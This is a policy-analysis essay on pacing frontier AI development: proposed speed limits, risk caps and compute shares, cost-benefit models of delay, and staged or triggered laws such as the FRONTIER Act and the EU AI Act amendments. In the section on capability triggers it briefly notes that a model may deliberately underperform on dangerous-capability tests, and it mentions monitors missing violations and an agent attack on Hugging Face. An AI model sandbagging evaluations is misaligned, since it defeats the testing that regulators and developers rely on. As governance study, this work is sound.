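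Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a federal law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside each company, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit is the most concrete element. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already waits 14 days, except for safety work. However, Amodei calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders replied within hours, proposing instead flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

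The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four options, which it calls tentative.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's speed limit | Using a new frontier model to build its successor | 60 to 90 days' wait |
| AI Futures Project: pause | All work on frontier capabilities | Temporary, with all computing power serving customers |
| AI Futures Project: computing shares | Computing power left for capability research | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research |
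| AI Futures Project: older models only | Using recent models for AI research | Models at least nine months old |
| AI Futures Project: risk cap | Existential risk from each company | 1% a month |

Amodei's speed limit is a much shorter version of the nine-month rule, with a wait of 90 days. In Gan's scenario, such a rule delays development by a year only if the research models have to be 21 months old. Amodei's limit would therefore slow development far less, but it would still give people time to study a model before it influenced the next one.

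The AI Futures Project considers the risk cap the best option if governments can run it well. Fixed computing shares gain most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak, but the project wants that time later, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with safety research. However, a risk cap relies on the judgement of outside assessors. Companies would pressure them, and a government could use their ratings to punish a company it disliked. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam made a similar objection to Amodei's plan, arguing that it has no provision for keeping the regulators themselves in check.

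The share of computing that a company devotes to safety research is easier to check, but inspectors may be unable to tell safety research from capability research. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish all work done with that share. A company that used it to improve capabilities would pay for the computing and give the results to its competitors.

Voluntary delays are harder to verify. After Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date or would see the new one. The 14-day wait has the same problem because Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research.

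### How much lead the proposals assume

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China in AI capabilities. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese developers rely partly on American algorithms and on distillation (training a model on another model's output). Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months.

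These estimates are shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain. He would try to keep the lead by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and preventing model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures could slow China down, but nobody knows by how many months. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the effective lead is larger than Amodei thinks it is. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined.

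A slowdown might even extend America's lead over China. The AI Futures Project argues that American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign governments, so China might soon obtain a model developed at full speed. If developers improved security while they slowed down, China could end up further behind. An agreement with China could provide years or even decades of extra time, but it would also leave large amounts of computing power unused, which developers could apply all at once if the agreement collapsed.

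### Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

Amodei would also like companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they supply, and an agreement to develop models more slowly could be such a restriction. A safety motive may not protect the companies from liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members, rejecting its argument that such bidding would endanger the public.

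Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) explains that the US government would have to grant an antitrust exemption before competitors could negotiate. Amodei wants companies to cooperate voluntarily because laws take time, but an exemption also requires the government to act. A company that delays its own model without consulting its rivals avoids the antitrust problem, as do companies that obey the same law.

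The exemption could also harm customers, because developers allowed to discuss release dates could use the same meetings to keep prices high. The government could reduce this risk by permitting agreements only on matters such as testing periods and by having an official attend the talks.

### Gan's model, step by step

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks whether a government can promise limits on both danger and delay. Gan models the period between automated software engineering and AI that surpasses top experts, which would last 18 months if development continued at full speed.

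A laboratory running at full speed uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months. Capability research also speeds up as models improve, because the models do some of the research.

When safety research gets its usual 5% of computing power, each month of it adds enough knowledge to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Moving all computing power into safety research raises that share twentyfold but makes learning only about 2.74 times as fast. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing, and the other half grows with the square root of the share, so the multiplier is 0.5 + 0.5 × √20.

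The government promises that the hazard will never exceed 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a foreign rival overtake the laboratory. Development may therefore take at most 30 months.

Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model (the danger from having it in use) would be about 57 times the ceiling. Halving it 5.8 times would bring it down to the ceiling. With all computing power in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so

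5.8 × 2.9 ≈ 17 months

At the productivity Gan assumes, the safety research would take 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 months. At half that productivity, it would take about 34 months, and the government would have to break one of its promises. To finish within 30 months, the research would have to be at least 17.2/30, or about 57%, as productive as Gan assumes.

A shorter lead raises the minimum productivity required of safety research. If the laboratory's lead allowed only six months of delay, it would have 24 months in total, and safety research would have to be at least 0.72 times as productive as assumed.

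### Safety work first, development later

Even 0.57 is too optimistic, because a laboratory that used all its computing power for safety would never develop the final model. Gan therefore examines a feasible policy, in which a laboratory does only safety research for a year and then develops its models at the original pace, a year behind schedule. Because its computing power quadruples during that year, capability research then needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%, leaving 87.5% for safety.

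This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Gan leaves open whether any policy would work between 0.57 and 0.69. Part of the gap arises because the simpler calculation leaves out step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model. At full pace, step hazard doubles the final hazard, so the laboratory has to halve the hazard one more time.

At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers get nothing for the first 30 months, so over two years they lose all the value of AI services. Over five years they lose 13%, because in the model most of the value comes later, when computing power is far more abundant. A real developer would have to find another way to pay its bills during those 30 months.

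Gan also considers cheaper policies. The table gives productivity as a multiple of the assumed value, and the chance of catastrophe if that value is correct.

| Policy | Lowest productivity that works | Services lost over five years | Services lost over two years | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year of safety work, then all spare computing on safety | 0.69 | 13% | 100% | 2% |
| 7.5 months of safety work, then 40% of computing on safety | 1.00 | 4.1% | 52% | 8% |
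| A year of safety work, then 5% of computing on safety | 1.08 | 4.7% | 51% | 9% |

Better evidence that safety research works would therefore save customers a lot. A government that could rule out the research being less productive than assumed could choose the policy that costs 4.1% instead of 13%.

The ceiling alone does not guarantee a low total risk. A hazard at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe over 30 months. The results are much better than that because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the period.

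### Where the 75% and the 8% come from

The 75% is a judgement that the AI Futures Project offered "for the sake of example" as what risk assessors might conclude about development at full speed. It said that the project was highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. The 8% from Gan's model also depends on this judgement.

The two percentages are also calculated with different values for the productivity of safety research. The 8% chance of catastrophe under the policy is for a productivity of 0.69, the lowest value at which the policy works as promised. The 75% chance under full-speed development is for the full assumed value, and it would be higher at 0.69. At the full assumed value, the policy leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe.

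The assumed productivity rests on another judgement by the AI Futures Project, that regulation based on risk assessments could lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculated that safety research would need a productivity of 8.3% a month to produce it. At that rate, a year of ordinary safety work removes about 64% of the later danger. This benefit is an assumption of the model, so the model's results cannot be evidence that a year of safety work would help this much.

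It also assumes that methods developed on today's models will still work on much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge lost its value as models improved, doing the safety work first would keep both promises only if safety research were more productive than Gan assumes.

If safety research achieves nothing, some forms of pacing are harmful. Gan's version of the computing shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models would be in use for longer. Allowing only models at least 21 months old for AI research would raise it by 16.8 points. A 12-month pause at the beginning would still lower it by 4.7 points, because the early models are fairly safe and computing power grows during the pause, which lets the laboratory pass through the dangerous stages faster afterward. That benefit disappears if very fast progress is disproportionately dangerous.

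The rule also determines whether overestimating productivity leads to more risk or a longer delay. Fixed computing shares keep development on schedule, so the risk is higher than planned. A hazard ceiling keeps the risk down by slowing the laboratory whenever the hazard is too high, but this lengthens the delay. In Gan's scenario, the delay is 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter.

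Readers who reject the 75% can apply the break-even test to their own number. If five years of AI services are worth $5 trillion, losing 13% of them costs $650 billion. Lowering the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8% is then worthwhile if a catastrophe would cost more than about $1 trillion. If the chance at full speed were only 5%, and all the hazards were scaled down in proportion, the chance under the policy would be about 0.3% and the break-even loss would be about $14 trillion. Someone who fears human extinction would still accept the policy, but someone who mainly expects expensive accidents would not.

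### When to fund safety research, and what prizes do

In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks when a laboratory should do its extra safety work and who should give up the computing power for it. Customers should usually give up more computing power early, because knowledge gained early protects more of the later development and customers value computing power more once the models have improved. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% for someone who starts from a lower estimate. Capability research keeps its full share of computing power, so no model is delayed.

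Taking computing power from capability research instead delays the final AI system. The loss from that delay grows with the extra computing power customers would receive once development was complete. Cutting research is the better choice for a laboratory that uses most of its computing power on it, because a small cut in a large share causes little delay. In the model, the threshold is about 64% of computing power. Gan cites the 2026 accounts of one frontier laboratory, in which at least 73% of computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

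Another companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates that three racing laboratories would take 18 months, while laboratories under a common rule would take 69. Gan also compares the two causes of this gap, the prize and each laboratory's neglect of the danger to the others. On average, the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the prize accounts for 44%. Below about 12%, the model cannot explain why laboratories would race at the assumed speed, so it is of little use to people who put the chance at 5% or 10%.

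All three papers have the same author and use the same scenario, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. If the AI Futures Project's judgements are wrong, the numerical results of all three will be wrong too.

### Growth against survival

Gan reports lost services and catastrophe risk separately and does not say how much of one would justify accepting the other. The economist Charles Jones makes this kind of comparison in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In one example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of human extinction. Society can use it for T years and then stop, keeping the gains.

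Suppose that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, and that a year of life is initially worth six years of consumption. Society should then choose T to maximise

e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T)

The model multiplies the chance of survival by the value of life after T years of growth. The best choice of T is 40 years, when consumption is about 55 times as high and the chance of extinction along the way is 33%.

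If extra consumption loses its value faster, the second factor might instead be 7 − e^(−0.1T). A year of life is still worth six years of consumption at the start, but society should stop after four and a half years, with a 4.4% chance of extinction. Growth and danger are the same in both cases, but the recommendation changes because people who are already comfortable gain less from becoming richer, while extinction would still kill them.

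Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also cures diseases, because the benefit is then longer life rather than more consumption. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he concludes that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk could be justified even if future generations are given no weight. He ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. Such a tax could fund a lot of safety work without imposing a fixed delay on development, though it might slow development somewhat by making chips more expensive.

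### The cost of waiting to people alive now

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers the interests of people who are already alive. Almost all of them will die within a century without a major medical advance, so Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. On this view, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

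Suppose that people have 40 years left to live on average, and would have 400 if superintelligence went well. If the only choice is between building it now and never building it, building it now increases their expected years of life as long as the chance that it kills them immediately is below 90%. If they discount future years at 3%, the 40 years are worth about 23 and the 400 years about 33, so the highest acceptable chance falls to about 30%. Discounting makes caution more attractive here because most of the extra years are far in the future.

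The pacing proposals would only postpone superintelligence. In many of the cases Bostrom considers, it is best to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. Gan's laboratory does its safety work first, but Bostrom points out that stronger models may make safety research more productive.

Gan tests this with a 12-month pause. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge loses its value, the best time to start the pause moves from the beginning to just after month nine. Pausing then lowers the chance of catastrophe from the original 75% to 27%, while pausing immediately lowers it to 30%, so the date matters much less than the pause itself. Waiting too long is still dangerous, because most of the risk comes near the end.

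### Assumptions that reverse the recommendation

A simple calculation shows when a year's delay helps people now alive. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Suppose that a successful superintelligence would have saved them all. Let H be the cumulative hazard without a delay, and q the share of it that a year of safety work removes. A person's chance of living to see a good outcome is e^(−H) without the delay and 0.9925 × e^(−H(1 − q)) with it. The delay helps if

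H × q > 0.0075

The table shows the result for different rates of safety progress. The top row uses the rate in Gan's scenario.

| Danger removed by a year of safety work | Lowest chance of catastrophe that justifies a year's delay | Best delay if the chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 1.2% | 3 years |
| 10% | 7.3% | 11 years |
| 1% | 53% | None |

With fast safety progress, even someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% should favour a year's delay. With progress of 10% a year, the same person should oppose it. Slower progress can also make the best delay longer, because each year still helps and much of the danger remains. Once progress is slow enough, waiting saves fewer people than it costs. (The 11 years are an overestimate, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.)

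The calculation leaves out the danger from existing models during the delay and the chance that a rival does not wait. It also assumes that superintelligence would end all deaths. If it would prevent only half of them, the delay would lead to half as many deaths, and a catastrophe risk of about 0.6% would justify the delay in the top row.

Whether the delay is worthwhile for people alive today also depends on how likely they are to die soon. For someone with a 10% chance of dying within the year, it is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is above about 15%, even with the fast progress in the top row. For a healthy young adult with a 0.1% chance of dying within the year, the threshold is about 0.2%.

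The case for delay is much stronger if future generations count, because extinction would prevent them from existing, while a year's delay would not kill them. If there would be a hundred future people for each person alive now, and all counted equally, the lowest chance of catastrophe that justifies a year's delay would fall from 1.2% to about 0.01%. The delay would still have to make AI safer, because otherwise people alive now would die waiting and no one would be protected later.

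## Rules that take effect in stages or when conditions are met

A legislature can pass a law now and have its duties begin later, on a fixed date or when a condition is met. Companies then pay little at first, and the law's supporters don't have to win another vote when the danger becomes clear. In the two-period example, a legislature that waits may lose that vote. But someone has to choose the date or condition in advance, and a poor choice can leave the public unprotected for years.

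### Waiting until compliance is cheap

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law and AI, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) propose laws that take effect once AI can do most of the compliance work. They assume that developers will build agents that can do a growing range of computer work, and that much of what AI safety laws require is such work. Agents could search other models for flaws, run safety tests, watch for incidents, write transparency reports and answer a regulator's questions. If both assumptions hold, a duty that is too expensive today may become affordable in a few years.

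Automation would not reduce some compliance costs. AI agents that work on computers cannot guard a data centre, and some tests need human experts to probe a model by hand. Better agents also cannot shorten a required six-month wait before developers distribute a model's weights. The law professor Paul Ohm has predicted that automation will bring compliance costs close to zero, but O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of the cost to remain.

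Automation mainly reduces the direct cost, which may be a small part of the total. In the earlier example, where a month's delay cost a developer €20 million, removing the entire direct cost would reduce the rule's total cost by only 4%. The value of a withheld release may even rise as models improve.

O'Keefe and Frazier suggest an "automatability trigger," which would delay a law until the tools it depends on exist. Their sample law would fine anyone who exported certain model weights without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million in computing power to train and that either raised a novice's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50% or halved the cost of doing so. The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test could identify such models. The test would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models, miss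 no more than 1% of dangerous ones, and cost no more than $10,000 per model. Every company would have to be able to buy it on fair terms. The numbers are placeholders, but a trigger like this could cap the cost for small companies as well as large ones. If such a law passed early, software companies would also know that there will be a market for the test.

The accuracy condition is hard to meet. To be 95% confident that a test misses at most 1% of dangerous models, an official would have to see it catch about 300 of them in a row. A law that waited for 300 such models to exist would take effect too late. Researchers could build dangerous models to try the test on, but a test that catches those may miss others. In the AI Security Institute's simulation, which involved a related task, the monitor missed at least 19% of violations.

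False alarms also bring back some of the human work, because experts have to sort them from the real ones. If one model in a thousand is dangerous, a test that wrongly flags 1% of harmless models will produce about ten false alarms for each real one.

O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge a more serious danger, that harmful capabilities may arrive before the tools that automate compliance. A trigger based on cost does not depend on the hazard. Suppose a duty costs $20 million a year. Of this, $5 million pays for work that AI cannot take over, and the other $15 million halves every year. The duty prevents a fifth of a $1 billion harm, whose hazard rate starts at 1% a year and doubles annually.

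| Years from now | Yearly cost of the duty | Yearly benefit of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million | $2 million |
| 1 | $12.5 million | $4 million |
| 2 | $8.8 million | $8 million |
| 3 | $6.9 million | $16 million |
| 4 | $5.9 million | $32 million |

The duty becomes worth its cost shortly after the end of the second year. A law that waits for the cost to fall to $6 million starts almost two years after that, and a law that waits for $5 million never starts. A legislature could limit the damage by setting a latest start date, or by letting the duty begin early if a model shows the dangerous ability. O'Keefe and Frazier say the appeal of their trigger depends on whether one worries more about regulating too soon or too late, and the two of them generally disagree on that question.

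### Thresholds for models and companies

Thresholds help lawmakers when they are uncertain which developers could cause a catastrophe and which can afford precautions. Computing power is a convenient measure because developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins, and because it predicts a model's cost and abilities reasonably well. In 2023, a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $100 million, so a law with that threshold would have applied only to rich companies. As computing gets cheaper, the same threshold applies to smaller companies too, so the vetoed SB 1047 also required a training cost above $100 million. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold.

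Training computation is now a weaker guide to what a model can do, because reasoning models give better answers when they compute for longer during use. This is one reason to regulate companies rather than models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), which suggests using a company's total spending on AI research and development to decide whether the rules apply. Much of the risk depends on how a company protects, tests and uses its models, so a rule for the whole company can cover work that a rule for each released model would miss. The Hugging Face attack supports their argument, because the agents ran mainly on an unreleased research model.

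Current laws mix the two approaches. SB 53 combines thresholds for computing power and revenue, and the RAISE Act also reserves some duties for large developers. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, has three tiers and adds spending as a criterion. Each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report at each release, and incident reports within 72 hours |
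| Large frontier developer | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published safety framework, yearly compliance audit, and regular summaries of internal-use risks |
| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

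Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, argues in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that tying the rules to research spending spares start-ups. The bill counts a company together with its affiliates, so a developer cannot avoid a tier by splitting itself up. But a developer must also have revenue to count as large under either SB 53 or the bill. A laboratory that spent $10 billion of its investors' money and sold nothing would not qualify, even if it were training one of the most powerful models in the world. It would have to report incidents but would not need a safety framework.

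The bill also lets the government raise its thresholds but not lower them. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review them at least every two years, taking account of better algorithms and hardware. Cheaper hardware may be a reason to raise the computing threshold, so that the law does not spread to small companies. But if better algorithms let a developer reach the same dangerous ability with a tenth of the computing, the threshold would have to fall to 10²⁵ to keep covering that ability, and Congress would have to pass another law to lower it.

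The bill is far from passing. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to two House committees on 23 July, the day its sponsors introduced it. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, is rewriting it and may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, her Republican partner. The new version would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

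### Capability triggers

A capability trigger requires stronger safeguards when a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability. For example, a developer might have to restrict access to a model once it can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Such a rule deals with uncertainty about when the danger will arrive. If the ability never appears, the developer pays for the tests but not for the safeguards.

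The trigger has to come early enough for the developer to build the safeguards. Suppose a model's ability doubles every d months, testers check it every i months, and the safeguards take b months to build. In the worst case, the ability passes the trigger just after a test, so nobody notices for i months. The trigger then has to be no higher than

dangerous level / 2^((i + b)/d)

If models' ability doubles every four months, tests take place every six months and the safeguards take nine months to build, the trigger must be about one-thirteenth of the dangerous level. With monthly tests and safeguards that take three months, the trigger can be as high as half the dangerous level. If the tests find only half of a model's real ability, because the testers lack skill or the model deliberately underperforms, both triggers must be half as high.

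These numbers depend on a scale on which ability grows smoothly, and nobody has one for most dangers. They still show that developers can set a higher trigger if they test often and prepare safeguards in advance. A very low trigger makes developers protect many models that will never be dangerous. They can reduce this burden by starting with inexpensive preparations, such as designing the access controls, and delaying the expensive restrictions until models are closer to the dangerous ability.

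Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would mostly choose their own triggers by setting thresholds for dangerous abilities in their safety frameworks. They could make a major change to a framework if they published a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore relax a threshold just as a valuable model was about to cross it. Anthropic has already dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. But a threshold that nobody can change may turn out to measure the wrong thing. One compromise would let developers tighten a threshold at once but require outside approval to relax it.

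The bill provides some outside control. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and review them every year. For very large developers, a licensed verifier would judge whether the framework and other precautions were adequate, and report at least every six months. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

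The bill's standard compares all the benefits of a model with its remaining risk, whereas the break-even test weighs each precaution separately. Suppose a model brings benefits of $10 billion and an expected loss from catastrophe of $1 billion, so it meets the standard. If a $10 million precaution would halve the risk, the developer should take it, since that would save an expected $500 million, but a verifier applying the standard literally would have no reason to require it.

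The government would also have an emergency trigger. If a verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. An emergency power imposes no burden until someone uses it, but it works only if the warning comes in time. A verifier that reported twice a year could have missed the July attack on Hugging Face, which lasted days.

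### Europe's moved deadlines and Illinois' planned one

A fixed date is simpler than a trigger and gives companies and regulators time to prepare, but it works only if people believe it will hold. The EU's AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start for many of its rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Companies cannot easily show that they comply until the technical standards are finished, but Hacker and colleagues reported in November 2025 that the standards were progressing slowly and that many countries had not set up their enforcement authorities on time.

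That same month, the European Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The high-risk rules would have started after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or on a final date if they never were. The final law uses fixed dates instead. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives these as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Fixed dates give companies more certainty and remove the incentive to delay the law by slowing work on standards. But the dates may arrive before the standards are ready, as the old date nearly did.

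The amendments postponed only part of the AI Act and added new prohibitions. They left the Act's general application date unchanged, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) says the amendments were meant to simplify the rules, reduce the burden on companies and address problems in implementing the Act.

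The Commission claimed that its wider digital package would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but the package also changed rules on data, privacy and cybersecurity, so this figure does not measure the savings from the delay alone. Postponing a duty saves a company the yearly costs during the delay, but the company still has to pay the set-up cost later. At CEPS' upper figures for a quality management system, a company that had not yet built one would save about €95,000 in maintenance over 16 months, and about €22,000 more if it could earn 5% a year on the money set aside for building the system. Together, these savings equal roughly a third of the set-up cost.

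A company that had already built its system would save much less, because it could not recover the set-up cost and would probably keep the system running. According to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published, redefining deadlines* (2026), the final text appeared on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline. A company that waited for the postponement therefore did better than one that had met the deadline. If companies expect another postponement, fewer will prepare for December 2027, and their lack of preparation will become an argument for moving the date again.

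The claimed savings also leave out what people lose. For 16 more months, someone wrongly rejected by a hiring system will lack the rules' protection. Even before the Commission published its proposal, civil society groups told Hacker and colleagues that lawmakers should not reopen or dilute the Act. Hacker and colleagues' short-term recommendations included changes to the deadlines, but they argued that simplification should not weaken safeguards. Delaying rules that could not have worked without standards gives up little protection, so their position makes sense for those rules. It makes less sense for duties that a company can meet without a standard, such as keeping records of how its system performs.

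Illinois planned from the beginning to have a year between the start of its law and the first audits. This gives auditors time to hire experts and developers time to write frameworks worth auditing. Planning the delay in advance also means that nobody has to pay for preparations that a late postponement would make unnecessary, and the state can see in 2027 whether enough auditors are available. But the plan depends on a guess that one year is long enough, and there will be no audits during that year even if the danger grows faster than legislators expected.

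The FRONTIER Act's ordinary compliance audits would start a year after the law passed, but very large developers would not have to hire a verifier until at least a year after the government licensed the first one with room for a client. This condition avoids Europe's problem of a duty that begins before anyone can help companies meet it. But the duty would never begin if the government licensed no verifiers, and a single licensed verifier would be enough to start the one-year wait. With several very large developers needing its services, that verifier could charge almost any price.

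A delayed start also gives opponents time to change a law before it takes effect. Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024 and then postponed it, and in May 2026 the governor signed a replacement before the original duties had begun. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the new law relies on notices to consumers, and the privacy group EPIC said it removed many important safety and testing requirements. Because the original duties never took effect, there are no results to show whether the delay helped or harmed Colorado.

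### Review and expiry clauses

A review clause requires officials to reconsider a rule at set times, and an expiry clause ends the rule unless someone renews it. Both are safeguards in case the rule was a mistake. Reviews cost little, but officials can carry them out and change nothing. An expiry clause has more force because the rule's supporters, rather than its opponents, have to win the next vote.

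Expiry is a disadvantage if the danger turns out to be real. In the two-period example, a permanent rule was worth 0.2. A rule that expires after the first period is worth 1.8 × v − 0.8, where v is the chance that the legislature renews it when the technology is dangerous. It is better than a permanent rule only if v is above about 56%, and better than waiting only if v exceeds the chance of passing a new law later by at least 44 percentage points. An expiry clause therefore makes early action attractive only when renewing a rule is much easier than passing one. This may be true if companies have already paid to comply and the rule has produced useful evidence. It is less likely if the rule is expensive and developers are waiting for it to end.

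Short expiry periods suit emergency powers, which officials might otherwise leave in place for too long. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order against a model would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only after finding again that the risk was imminent. This would protect a developer from an indefinite ban based on an outdated assessment of the risk. But some dangers cannot be removed in 90 days, and each renewal would give the developer another chance to press for the model's release.

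Legislators can also put an expiry date on a ban on regulation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Trahan and Obernolte that would have blocked state AI laws for three years. Such a limit would let companies follow one national standard for a while without permanently preventing states from acting. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, replied that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If a hazard doubled every year, it would be eight times as large by the time the states could respond.

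The outline that Trahan released on 19 November would instead make federal law a minimum and let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). States could then respond to a new danger at any time, and Illinois could probably keep audits stricter than the federal ones. But companies would lose the single standard that the original bill offered, and courts might have to decide which of two different safety rules protects people more.
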